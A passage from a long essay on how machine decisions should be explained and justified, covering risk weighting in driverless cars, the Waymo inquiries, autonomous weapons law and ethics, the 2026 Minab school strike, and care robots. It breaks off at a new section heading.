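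| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 | 0.008 × 0.9 = 0.0072 |
| Passenger's risk | 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 | 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 |
| Total risk | 0.021 | 0.0222 |
| Larger of the two risks | 0.018 | 0.015 |

Path A has the lower total, but path B has the smaller worst risk. Geisslinger and colleagues don't choose between these standards. Their formula for the cost of risk combines four principles, with weights ($w$) that set how much each one counts:

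$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk per person, which favours A (0.0105 against 0.0111). $J_E$ is the gap between people's risks, which favours B (0.0078 against 0.015). $J_M$ depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however improbable. The car might hit the cyclist on either path, with a harm of 0.9, so $J_M$ favours neither. $J_R$ discounts a risk when the person facing it is responsible for it. If the cyclist had ridden through a red light and the designers therefore counted only half her risk, the totals would be 0.012 for A and 0.0186 for B.

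If the cyclist has done nothing wrong and the weights are equal, the car takes path B. It would take path A only if equality had less than a twelfth of the weight of average risk. A log of the calculation would explain the choice completely, but the passenger could still ask why equality got the weight it did.

Geisslinger and colleagues do not set the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. A maximum of 0.016, for example, would rule out path A whatever the weights. They want these values to come from a social consensus among all road users, but they also want to let individual users choose them. These aims conflict, because a passenger who picks the weights also picks the cyclist's risk. They cite evidence that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the risk to others.

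The researchers compared their ethical planner, with equal weights, to a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk. Across 2,000 simulated scenarios, the ethical planner reduced the highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the risks to the car were similar. But the total harm to other road users in simulated accidents was about the same with both planners. There were few accidents, so this doesn't show that the formula fails, but the evidence that it prevents injuries is weaker than the evidence that it redistributes estimated risk.

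### To whom can each path be justified?

The case for path A is strongest for people who are equally likely to be the cyclist or the passenger, because their average risk is lower if cars take A. But many cyclists will never ride in a driverless taxi. The cyclist in the roadworks can complain that path A gives her six times the passenger's risk, on a journey that benefits only him. The passenger can complain that path B adds 0.012 to his risk and lowers hers by only 0.0108. Path B seems easier to defend to both of them, since he chose to get into the car and the total risk rises by only 0.0012. If the totals differed more, this would be much less clear.

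Public-reason views, which derive from the philosopher John Rawls, hold that rules for shared institutions should rest on reasons that people with different moral outlooks can accept. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (Brändle and Schmidt 2021) applies this idea to driverless cars. A company could not defend its policy by saying that utilitarianism is true, because many road users reasonably reject it. Nor could it say that passengers are paying customers, because that gives a cyclist no reason to accept more risk. This excludes the selfish planner, but it probably doesn't decide between A and B, because a cyclist and a passenger could each recognise both a lower total and a smaller worst risk as reasons. It does seem to require the company to publish the weights, since nobody can accept or reject a policy they don't know about. Unlike the targets of a weapon, people on the road also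 share the benefits of the traffic that puts them at risk.

A Kantian paper, *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, argues that cars should follow duties of right, not duties of virtue. Duties of right are those that others may legitimately enforce, and they concern only outward conduct. Someone who honours a contract only because they fear a lawsuit has still met the legal duty. A car can therefore meet such duties without having motives, and the reason that makes its act right need not be the reason it acted. The paper also rejects opinion polls as a guide. In a huge online experiment, most people wanted a car with failed brakes to spare the many over the few, but they also preferred to spare rich people over poor ones and fit people over overweight ones. A car that acted on those preferences would impose one group's ethics on everybody else.

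Duties of right sometimes conflict, as when a car with failed brakes must hit either one person or five. The paper rejects the answer of violating the fewest duties, because the one person would still have a complaint. It argues that nobody could consent to the enforcement of contradictory duties, so neither duty is rightfully enforceable while they conflict. Lawmakers have to revise the duties until they are consistent. On this view, the car only has to show that it followed the law, and the legislature has to justify the law.

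A duty of right works well where the law is specific. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking cyclists at up to 30 mph. If path A leaves only one metre, a car that follows the code should not plan to take it. But the law leaves many risks unassigned, and if both paths were legal, the duty would not tell the car which to take.

Other philosophers think the debate about crashes has the wrong focus. *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, by Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, summarises two of them. Himmelreich recommends studying everyday situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility or turning left across oncoming traffic. Roff points out that a real car makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, whereas the standard dilemmas give it one choice with known consequences. Both see the design of driving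 software as a political matter. The paper goes further and denies that it is a moral question at all. It argues that a driver asks what "I" should do about other people's interests, while a community that regulates cars asks what "we" should do to achieve its ends.

The cyclist might agree that the focus is wrong. Her best question is probably why the car overtook her in roadworks at all, because if it had stayed behind her, it would not have had to choose between A and B. Geisslinger and colleagues use their maximum acceptable risk to stop a car from overtaking a cyclist when it can safely wait. But waiting delays the passenger, so someone still has to decide how much delay to accept to reduce the cyclist's risk. An extreme case like the wobble is useful mainly because it reveals weights that also apply in ordinary traffic.

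*Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Martins Martinho Bessa, 2022) reviewed industry reports on driverless cars alongside the scientific literature. Dilemmas about whom to hit dominated the academic work on ethics. The industry reports did not address them, although they alluded to extreme situations in which a crash is unavoidable. Companies seemed to prefer designs that minimise their liability, relying on traffic rules, fast investigations and collision avoidance. This approach fits the view that dilemmas are a distraction, but a company still can't avoid having a policy on how close to pass a cyclist. If it doesn't publish that policy, cyclists can't contest it until after someone is hurt.

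### What the law asks for in advance

Germany's road traffic law, under a 2021 act on autonomous driving, requires a car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it can't avoid all harm, it must give the protection of human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

This rule excludes some bad reasons, so nobody will be told that a car endangered them because they were old. It doesn't settle the case of the cyclist and the passenger, because either path can be justified without reference to who they are, and the rule doesn't determine which good reason should prevail.

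Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies more on general principles. The government must publish a statement of safety principles and use it to decide whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of the statement, proposes the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". The department considers this a higher standard than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

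The draft translates this standard into ten principles, such as obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. It sets no numerical target, partly because Britain has too few driverless cars to test whether they meet it. People in public workshops also tended to describe careful driving in terms of how someone drives, not statistics. So even if a car's software works entirely by weighing risks, its maker will have to defend it largely by the norms people apply to human drivers. Outcomes matter later, when the government reports each year on how safely the cars have driven.

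The sixth principle comes closest to addressing the choice between the two paths. It requires cars to minimise risk to occupants and other road users while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Whether this protects cyclists depends on the baseline used to measure an increase. Suppose that with human drivers, the cyclist's risk in the roadworks would be 0.02 and the passenger's 0.004. Path A lowers both. Path B lowers the cyclist's risk much further but nearly quadruples the passenger's. If cars often faced this choice, the principle could count against Path B, even though it shares risk more equally. The final version should probably specify the baseline.

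The department considered a principle of explainability but left it out because it thinks other parts of the regulations can deal with explainability better. Those parts are unfinished. A separate consultation on data collection and incident investigation closed in March 2026. After the draft principles came out, the law firm Simmons & Simmons noted in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* that the government had not yet responded. The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

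Since 22 May 2026, companies have been able to apply to run driverless pilot services. But *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that nobody was using this option. London's first robotaxis, which the British company Wayve runs with Uber, operate as private hire vehicles, so the law requires a human driver.

A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which could take effect in early 2027, would require manufacturers to justify a car's safety in advance and in more detail. They would have to provide a safety case, a structured set of claims about the car's safety with arguments and evidence for each. One claim might be that the car drives slowly enough near schools to stop for a child who runs out.

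### During the ride

Passengers need much less explanation than a regulator does. If the car brakes hard, they mostly want to know that it had a reason and whether they should do anything. Koo and colleagues (2015), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages in a driving simulator where the car sometimes braked by itself. People drove better and were happier when the message gave the reason, such as an obstacle ahead, than when it only announced the braking. They drove most safely when they heard both, but they also had more negative feelings. These people still had to steer, so someone with no controls probably needs even less explanation.

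Some driving models can now produce reasons for their driving. Wayve's LINGO-2 (2024) generates commentary as it drives. Alpamayo-R1 (2025), a model from the chip company NVIDIA, writes a short chain of causes before it produces a path. Its developers trained it further so that the reasoning and the path would match more often.

A driving model's stated reasoning can match the car's path without giving the real reason for it. A model that writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian may be slowing for the van in front. Engineers can check by replaying the scene in a simulator without the pedestrian to see whether the car still slows. An occasional wrong reason does little harm to a passenger, but it could keep an investigator from finding the fault that caused a crash.

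### What Waymo had to disclose

Five days after the collision in Santa Monica, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation. NHTSA (2026) wanted to know whether the taxi had exercised "appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time and children were present. The agency planned to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools and what the car did after the impact.

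The questions that Waymo had to answer cover nearly everything a person could want explained:

- video from 30 seconds before contact until the end of the crash
- the same scene synchronised with the paths the car was planning, its predictions of where other road users would go, and everyone's speed
- a "brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to the collision, with extra material if the video did not make the car's behaviour fully interpretable
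- how the cars recognise school zones and children, and the reasons for any differences in how they treat school zones in different places
- what Waymo thought had caused the incident, and any changes it had made or planned.

To answer the first three items, Waymo has to give a causal account that includes evidence from the planner. The question about school zones is about the reasons behind a policy, so answering it is close to giving a justification. But the public copy of Waymo's reply contains only the questions. Companies have legitimate secrets, but the girl's parents have a stronger claim than most people to the brief explanation that the public copy leaves out.

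Waymo's public justification was that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If the model is right, this contrastive account is a good answer to the charge that the car reacted badly once she appeared. But it doesn't address NHTSA's question of whether the car should have been going more slowly before then.

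In March, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent body that investigates accidents, published preliminary facts about the crash in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The speed limit at the spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. The taxi slowed from about 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit the student, which reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is only 225, a car that braked equally hard from 15 mph, starting at the same point, would have stopped before it reached her.

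This rough calculation, based on rounded speeds, shows that a difference of two miles an hour may have determined whether the car touched her. It doesn't show that the taxi broke any rule. The taxi was empty, so driving more slowly wouldn't have delayed anyone on board. Waymo might reasonably argue that cars can't crawl past every line of parked vehicles in a city, but it should make that argument in advance, to parents among others.

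NHTSA's opening notice said the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB corrected this after viewing footage from the taxi and a school camera, reporting that the SUV was waiting in a queue at a stop sign and that she had got out of the car behind it. A careful driver might treat a line of cars outside a school differently from one badly parked car, because any of their doors might open.

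### What the record has to contain

Explaining a crash requires recordings. New cars in the European Union must have an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar data from just before, during and after a crash. This data can show that a car braked from 17 mph, but not why it was travelling at that speed or whether it had detected a nearby school.

Even establishing who made a decision may not be enough. Eleven days before the Santa Monica collision, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. A log of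 the car's movements would make it look as if the car had ignored a stop signal, when it had stopped, queried the assistant and received a wrong answer. The assistant and whoever designed the procedure therefore have much of the explaining to do. This doesn't excuse Waymo, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 of its vehicles over school bus safety, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

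Germany's 2021 act would capture an exchange like this, because it requires the storage of commands and information sent to the car from outside, along with the car's position, speed and software status. The requirement applies after near misses and unplanned swerves as well as crashes. It doesn't cover the options that the planner rejected or the risks it assigned to them. If a German car took path A, the stored data might show how close it came to the cyclist, but not that the software had rejected a path with a lower maximum risk.

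In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a fuller record, which they called an ethical black box. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would store data from a robot's sensors, motors and decision-making. *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, by Kunze, Gunes and colleagues, explains that the box makes no ethical decisions. Its name reflects the view that it would be irresponsible to put a robot into use without one.

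Kunze and colleagues want investigators to be able to question such a record in ordinary language. They imagine an inquiry after a factory robot's arm injures someone. The robot reports that it was doing an assembly task alone, that somebody entered its workspace at 10:29, and that it detected unusual forces on its arm at 10:34. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that phrases these answers might not reason properly from the stored data, so an investigator would still need the data itself.

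The robot gives only causal answers in this dialogue. An investigator would naturally ask next why it was still moving five minutes after someone came within reach. To answer that, the record would need to include any norm the robot had about people in its workspace and whether it applied that norm. If it had none, the investigator should ask the designers instead.

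## What must be accounted for when a machine helps to kill in war?

Unlike a driverless car, a weapon may kill people while working exactly as its makers intended. The laws of war let soldiers kill enemy soldiers, and even let them attack when they expect some civilians to die. An account of a strike therefore has to show that the law allowed the deaths. The people with the most reason to ask for this account may be dead or live in a country that the attacker doesn't answer to.

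The Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both define an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) points out that by this definition armies have used autonomous weapons for decades, including missiles that home in on radar signals. Some military software only recommends targets, and a person decides whether to attack.

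### Three tests for an attack

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to destroy a rocket launcher beside an apartment block and lets the drone decide when and how to attack. The attack must pass three tests under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts the basic tests as binding on its forces.

The test of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. It protects civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Attackers may not aim at protected civilians even if killing them would end the war sooner. If it is unclear whether a man walking towards a launcher is a civilian, the attacker must treat him as one.

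The test of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) calls proportionality a computational task at which machines are better than people. That may be true of estimating how far a blast will reach, but somebody must decide how much destroying a rocket launcher is worth before any calculation can show whether two civilian deaths are too many.

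The test of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, give a warning if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Lawyers generally judge precautions and proportionality by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time.

| Test | What it rests on | What an account of the strike has to show |
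|---|---|---|
| Distinction | A firm rule | What the attacker took the target to be, on what evidence, and how it handled doubt |
| Proportionality | A weighing of outcomes | The civilian harm and military advantage it expected, and why the harm was not excessive |
| Precautions | A standard of reasonable conduct | What else it could have checked or tried, and why it did not |

A machine built on only one kind of moral reasoning would therefore struggle to justify a strike. If it only maximised utility, it might attack the residents to shorten the war. If it only followed rules, it could show that the launcher was a lawful target, but not that the residents' deaths were acceptable given what the strike would gain.

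*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) doubts that autonomous weapons can fit these laws at all, because the laws assume human capacities and limitations. It argues that machines cannot understand human contexts and have no conception of the value of life. The paper replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who thinks such critics idealise human soldiers.

Some evidence supports Heller. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike killed ten people near Kabul's airport. *Above the Law* (2023) uses the strike to open its discussion of how bias affects people who watch drone footage. The operators had followed a car for hours, believing it carried a bomb. The US military defended the strike, then admitted 19 days later that all ten were civilians, seven of them children. The operators had every capacity the law assumes and still misread what they saw, but investigators could at least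 ask them what they had believed and why.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to program the tests is the ethical governor, which Arkin set out in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). In a contribution to *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, Arkin, who does not favour such weapons in themselves, calls the present number of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and argues that technology should reduce it.

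The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It first checks the proposal against constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when to fire. Some constraints forbid attacks, for instance near a protected building, and others require them. The robot may fire only if no constraint forbids the attack and at least one requires it. The governor then compares the available weapons and firing positions to find a combination that will probably destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every option would do too much harm given the target's importance, it blocks the attack.

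For the launcher beside the apartment block, the second stage might compare these invented figures:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 95% | 3 |
| Small missile | 80% | 0.4 |

If the mission needs at least a 75 percent chance of success, the governor picks the missile. The governor could report that the target matched a launcher, that an order covered launchers, that no prohibition applied, and that the bomb would probably have killed more civilians. That report would be a faithful contrastive explanation, like the shopping robot's. But if a resident's family asks why 0.4 expected deaths was acceptable, the officers who set the governor's limit have to answer.

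The governor gives a more satisfying explanation when it refuses to fire. One of Arkin's simulations drew on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces saw a large group of Taliban fighters gathered at a cemetery and held fire. The simulated drone also holds fire, and it can report which constraint stopped it. Arkin's design lets an operator override a refusal, but it records the override so that the operator has to answer for it.

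The governor is weakest on distinction because it relies on other software to identify what is on the ground. If that software labels a wedding party as a convoy, the governor will apply the law correctly to a false description. Its report would show investigators which description it acted on, but not why that description was wrong.

According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, Arkin wants a robot that behaves better than the average human soldier, even if it isn't perfect. He relies mainly on a US Army survey from the Iraq War, in which troops admitted to committing war crimes or seeing ones that nobody reported. If a robot broke the law less often than those troops, that would be a good advance justification for using it. But it would mean little to a family whose relative the robot killed by mistake, and they would still want to know how the mistake happened.

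### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that even a robot that never attacked the wrong person would be objectionable. They offer two objections intended to hold however much the technology improves.

One objection to autonomous weapons, drawn partly from McDowell, is that moral judgement cannot be codified. On this view, a programmed machine can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can reduce that judgement to a list of instructions. Since nobody can, the machine will never have it. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) replies that machines can learn from large sets of examples without anyone writing the principles down. Language models have since made this reply much stronger, at least with respect to the quality of their verdicts.

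Purves and colleagues also consider whether a machine without moral judgement might still do better than a person. They distinguish mistakes of fact, mistakes of moral judgement, and mistakes in carrying out a sound decision, such as firing too late. A machine might make so few mistakes of fact and execution that it did better overall. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* compares a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks a wrong target 20 percent of the time with a machine that has no moral judgement but picks a wrong target 5 percent of the time. The machine would pick 15 fewer wrong targets in 100 attacks, which is hard to give up for the sake of the soldier's better judgement.

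Their second objection is meant to hold even then. It has four steps:

1. Just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the law, requires a state to go to war with the right intention. Having a just cause is not enough.
2. The same requirement applies to anyone who decides matters of life and death during the war.
3. Acting for a reason takes mental states, such as beliefs and desires, or an ability to treat something as a reason. Machines have neither.
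4. An autonomous weapon therefore cannot kill for the right reasons, even when such reasons exist.

To support the second step, Purves and colleagues imagine a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against an invasion. He kills only enemy combatants and follows all the rules, but he never sees the harm he causes as a reason to hold back. They argue that if it seems wrong to send him, it is also wrong to send a machine. Armies do recruit a few sociopaths by accident, but using autonomous weapons would be more like recruiting them as a matter of policy. Purves and colleagues treat this as a serious objection that other considerations can outweigh, such as the machines making far fewer mistakes.

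On this view, an autonomous weapon is always like the hospital robot that stops for the fallen man only because he is in its way. People may be able to justify what the weapon did, but not by citing its own reasons.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, later conceded that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons also can't act for wrong ones, such as hatred or revenge. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, goes further. Judging by reasons alone, Young ranks such a machine below ideal troops but above ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not.

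*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues against the idea that a weapon could make genuine decisions and yet bear no responsibility for them. A weapon that really decides is an agent and can have reasons. Otherwise, the decision and the reasons for it belong to the people who built and deployed the weapon.

This seems right for some weapons but too hasty for others. Suppose a commander fires a radar-seeking missile at an air defence site that is shooting down aircraft. The commander has a reason to attack that site, and the missile carries out the decision. Suppose instead that the commander sends a drone to search 100 square kilometres for ten hours and attack any armed group it finds. If it kills a young soldier in the eighth hour, his parents may ask why it attacked him. The commander had a reason for the search, but nobody had a reason to attack him in particular or even knew he was there.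 As the search gets wider, the commander's account becomes more a justification of a policy and less an explanation of any one death.

Skerker and colleagues have since proposed a different objection. They suggest that soldiers on both sides make a kind of contract, in which each gives up the right not to be attacked. But they give it up only to agents who can weigh moral reasons and understand the value of human life. A machine can't understand that value, they argue, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. On this view, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon lets it attack soldiers who never gave up their right not to be attacked by a machine.

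The argument explains why a soldier might resent a machine more than a sniper, which is much of its purpose. It is less convincing as a reason to ban the machine. The argument as Skerker and colleagues present it covers only volunteers, and few soldiers have ever considered which kinds of agent may kill them. If they did, many might prefer whichever attacker was less likely to hit them after they surrendered.

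### Why not object to driverless cars too?

A driverless car can't act for the right reasons either, and it sometimes makes choices that put lives at risk. Purves and colleagues don't want to condemn such cars, so they point to two differences from autonomous weapons. Driverless cars are meant to make travel safer, and deadly choices are not part of their normal work. They also make such choices rarely, while a weapon makes them constantly.

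Dombrovszki rejects both differences and thinks that people are biased against weapons. Dombrovszki argues that only accidental killings of civilians should count, since combatants are legitimate targets, and that this makes the difference in frequency much smaller. But Purves and colleagues think that combatants, too, must be killed for the right reasons, so Dombrovszki assumes what they deny. Dombrovszki is more persuasive in asking how many deadly decisions are acceptable over a machine's lifetime, because Purves and colleagues give no figure.

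Dombrovszki answers the objection about purpose by saying that armies would also use autonomous weapons for good ends, such as protecting civilians and ending a just war sooner. Commanders also answer for what their soldiers do, so it may be enough for commanders to have the right intentions. Dombrovszki says the likeness to a sociopath is deliberate, since armies want machines that follow orders exactly and have no feelings about them.

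Purves and colleagues accept that their distinction might fail, and say that perhaps no autonomous system should then make serious moral decisions. That would be a serious drawback of their argument if driverless cars save many lives. Eggert's *Autonomised harming* also treats cars and weapons together, as cases of delegating decisions about harm to artificial agents that have neither rights nor duties.

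It may be better to distinguish autonomous weapons from self-driving cars by what their makers can say to the people at risk. A company can tell a cyclist that its driving policy keeps everyone's risk low, including hers. An army can't tell an enemy soldier that its targeting policy is for his benefit, but it can tell him that it accepts the same limits on attacks against its own soldiers and that it will spare him if he surrenders. To say this truthfully, it needs a weapon that can recognise surrender, whether or not the weapon acts for reasons.

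### What orders excuse

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) tested how people judge humans and machines that make the same military decision. In three studies, participants read about a plan to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound, even though the strike would risk a child's life. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched the strike, or cancelled it and risked a terrorist attack.

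Only 72 percent of participants were comfortable judging the AI in moral terms, and only 51 percent were comfortable judging the autonomous drone that way. Those who were comfortable held the human, the AI and the drone to the same norm, and more than 80 percent said that the agent should launch. But they blamed humans and machines differently, depending on whether the agent launched or cancelled.

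Malle and colleagues attribute this to the chain of command. Because people see a pilot as part of a military hierarchy, a pilot who launches a strike can point out that superiors approved it. People less readily see a machine as part of that hierarchy, so they don't excuse it in the same way. The blame results exclude everyone who found it odd to judge a machine, so they may not represent the public as a whole.

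A machine is more tightly bound by its instructions than any pilot, so this reaction is understandable but slightly backwards. An account of the machine's strike could correct the mistake by naming the officer who approved the mission and stating the limits that officer set, so that blame falls on someone who can answer for the strike.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow fears that nobody will be responsible when a highly autonomous weapon kills. In a 2007 article that Skerker and colleagues summarise, he argues that waging war is wrong unless someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths. The weapon's programmers could not foresee what it would do, its commander could not control it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. A natural reply is that a commander who uses a weapon without knowing what it will do is responsible for that choice. This reply works only if commanders know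 enough about the weapon to have refused it.

In their research on trust, Kox and colleagues cite experiments by Hidalgo, who concluded that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, claiming an intention to protect civilians will help a pilot more than a drone. But in Kox's own military game, it made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot. In a follow-up, instead of citing lost time, the partner could say that headquarters had ordered the fast route. If this restored trust in the human but not in the robot, it would support the chain-of-command explanation.

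Kox and colleagues add that a robot's trade-offs reflect the preferences of its developers. A soldier who loses trust in a robot because it put speed before safety may therefore have a complaint against whoever made speed the priority.

### Who needs an explanation, and when?

Wood argues that explainable AI, which can give people reasons for its outputs, matters less in combat than official policies suggest. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An operator needs to know when a radar-seeking missile will work and when it won't, and training can teach this without explaining the engineering. Even when a system is opaque, its opacity may be harmless if its decisions carry little moral risk. AI pilots have beaten humans in simulated dogfights, and nobody can fully explain their manoeuvres, but they are unlikely to mistake a civilian for an enemy fighter jet.

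When a weapon operates without supervision, explanations during an attack are useless because nobody is there to read them. Reading explanations beforehand would not help much either. The weapon might meet so many situations, varying in light, weather and viewing angle, that a complete list of explanations would be too long to read and a short one would leave out too much.

Wood gives several reasons to be cautious about explanations even when a person supervises the weapon. The supervisor has little time to read them, and longer explanations demand more time and expertise. Explanations can also mislead. In a well-known example, an image classifier produced nearly identical heat maps as evidence that a picture showed a husky and that it showed a flute. Armies might also assume that anyone can supervise a system that explains itself, and cut back on training. Wood would rather have operators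 train with one system until they can predict what it will do, and compares this to working with animals in combat.

The hospital study by Jabbour and colleagues supports Wood on the main point, since explanations did little to protect even clinicians from a biased model. But prediction has limits too. An operator might watch a weapon pick out fuel trucks correctly in 200 exercises without realising that it responds to any large cylinder on wheels. The error would appear only when the weapon encountered a water tanker.

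Wood does see value in explanations before and after combat, when engineers design a system or find out why it went wrong. Investigators also apply the three legal tests after the event, and they need to know how the weapon classified its target and what else it could have done. So even a weapon that gives no explanation during an attack should record this information, much as a driverless car should for a crash inquiry.

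### What governments ask for

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The state must therefore prepare a justification in advance, but it doesn't have to publish the result.

American policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, though the department can waive this when the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The department can rewrite it without asking Congress because it is a policy rather than a law.

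The Red Cross went further in 2021, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target, the area and the duration of use. Such limits would help in the case of the soldier killed in the eighth hour, because a commander can know more about whom a weapon will kill when its search is narrower and shorter.

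Governments have discussed these questions at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. A group of government experts was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Its drafts proposed banning some weapons and requiring human judgement and control over the others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of that year.

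None of this ensures that outsiders receive an account. *Through a Glass, Darkly* notes that Israel has said little about the workings of the software that helped it generate targets in Gaza. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* calls this a double black box, because an opaque system operates inside a secretive institution. Armies have good reason to keep some things secret, since an enemy who knows how a weapon identifies targets can fool it. But once a strike has destroyed a particular building, this is a weak reason for withholding what the building was listed as.

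### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows what happens when such an account is missing. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children.

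The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. By 26 November, the US Department of Defense had not released its findings.

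Having a human make the final decision provides less assurance than it seems to. In The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery describes forces processing about a thousand potential targets a day during the operation, with a human still in the loop. A thousand targets in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each if one team checks them all, or about 14 minutes if ten teams share the work. That may be long enough to confirm that a building matches its database entry, but it is probably too short to find out whether the entry is years out of date, unless the team sees a warning that someone has already raised.

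The legal tests show what the families and the public need to know. To judge distinction, they need to know how the target list classified the building. To judge precautions, they need to know when somebody last checked that classification and what happened to the warnings. Proportionality matters if the attackers knew that children were there and were aiming at something nearby. The attackers then have to say how many deaths they expected and what they hoped to gain.

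The answers would also show who has to explain the rest. If the software recommended the school because it misread a recent image, Palantir and the officials who tested Maven would have to explain the error. If it correctly passed on an outdated record, the agency that kept it would have to explain why nobody had updated it. If an officer saw a warning and approved the strike anyway, the officer would have to explain that decision, and errors in the software or the record would not excuse it.

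## What does a care robot owe the person it looks after?

A care robot makes decisions about someone who lives with it, perhaps for years, whereas the families in Minab never met the people who chose the target. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who defines care robots as those that assist, support or care for sick, disabled, young, elderly or otherwise vulnerable people at home, in hospital or elsewhere.

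Suppose a care robot looks after Edith, who is 84, lives alone and has early dementia. It reminds her to take her heart tablets, and one evening she refuses. She depends on the robot, so she can't easily send it away if she dislikes its answers. It sees things in her home that she would never show a doctor. What it tells her that evening may affect whether she cooperates the next day, though she may also misunderstand it or forget it within an hour. A hospital patient can consent to a treatment after one conversation, but Edith's robot makes new decisions every day, including on days when she is confused.

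In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), caregivers stressed that patients and staff need clear guidance, before a robot starts work, on how it operates and what it is for. One caregiver expected some patients to be afraid of a medicine cart that moves by itself. Caregivers also asked who would be responsible if a robot delivered the wrong medicine. The review *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) found the same question in the literature, along with the question of whose interests should come first. It concludes that sweeping judgements about these robots are often misplaced, because so much depends on the particular people giving and receiving care.

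### An account as part of the care

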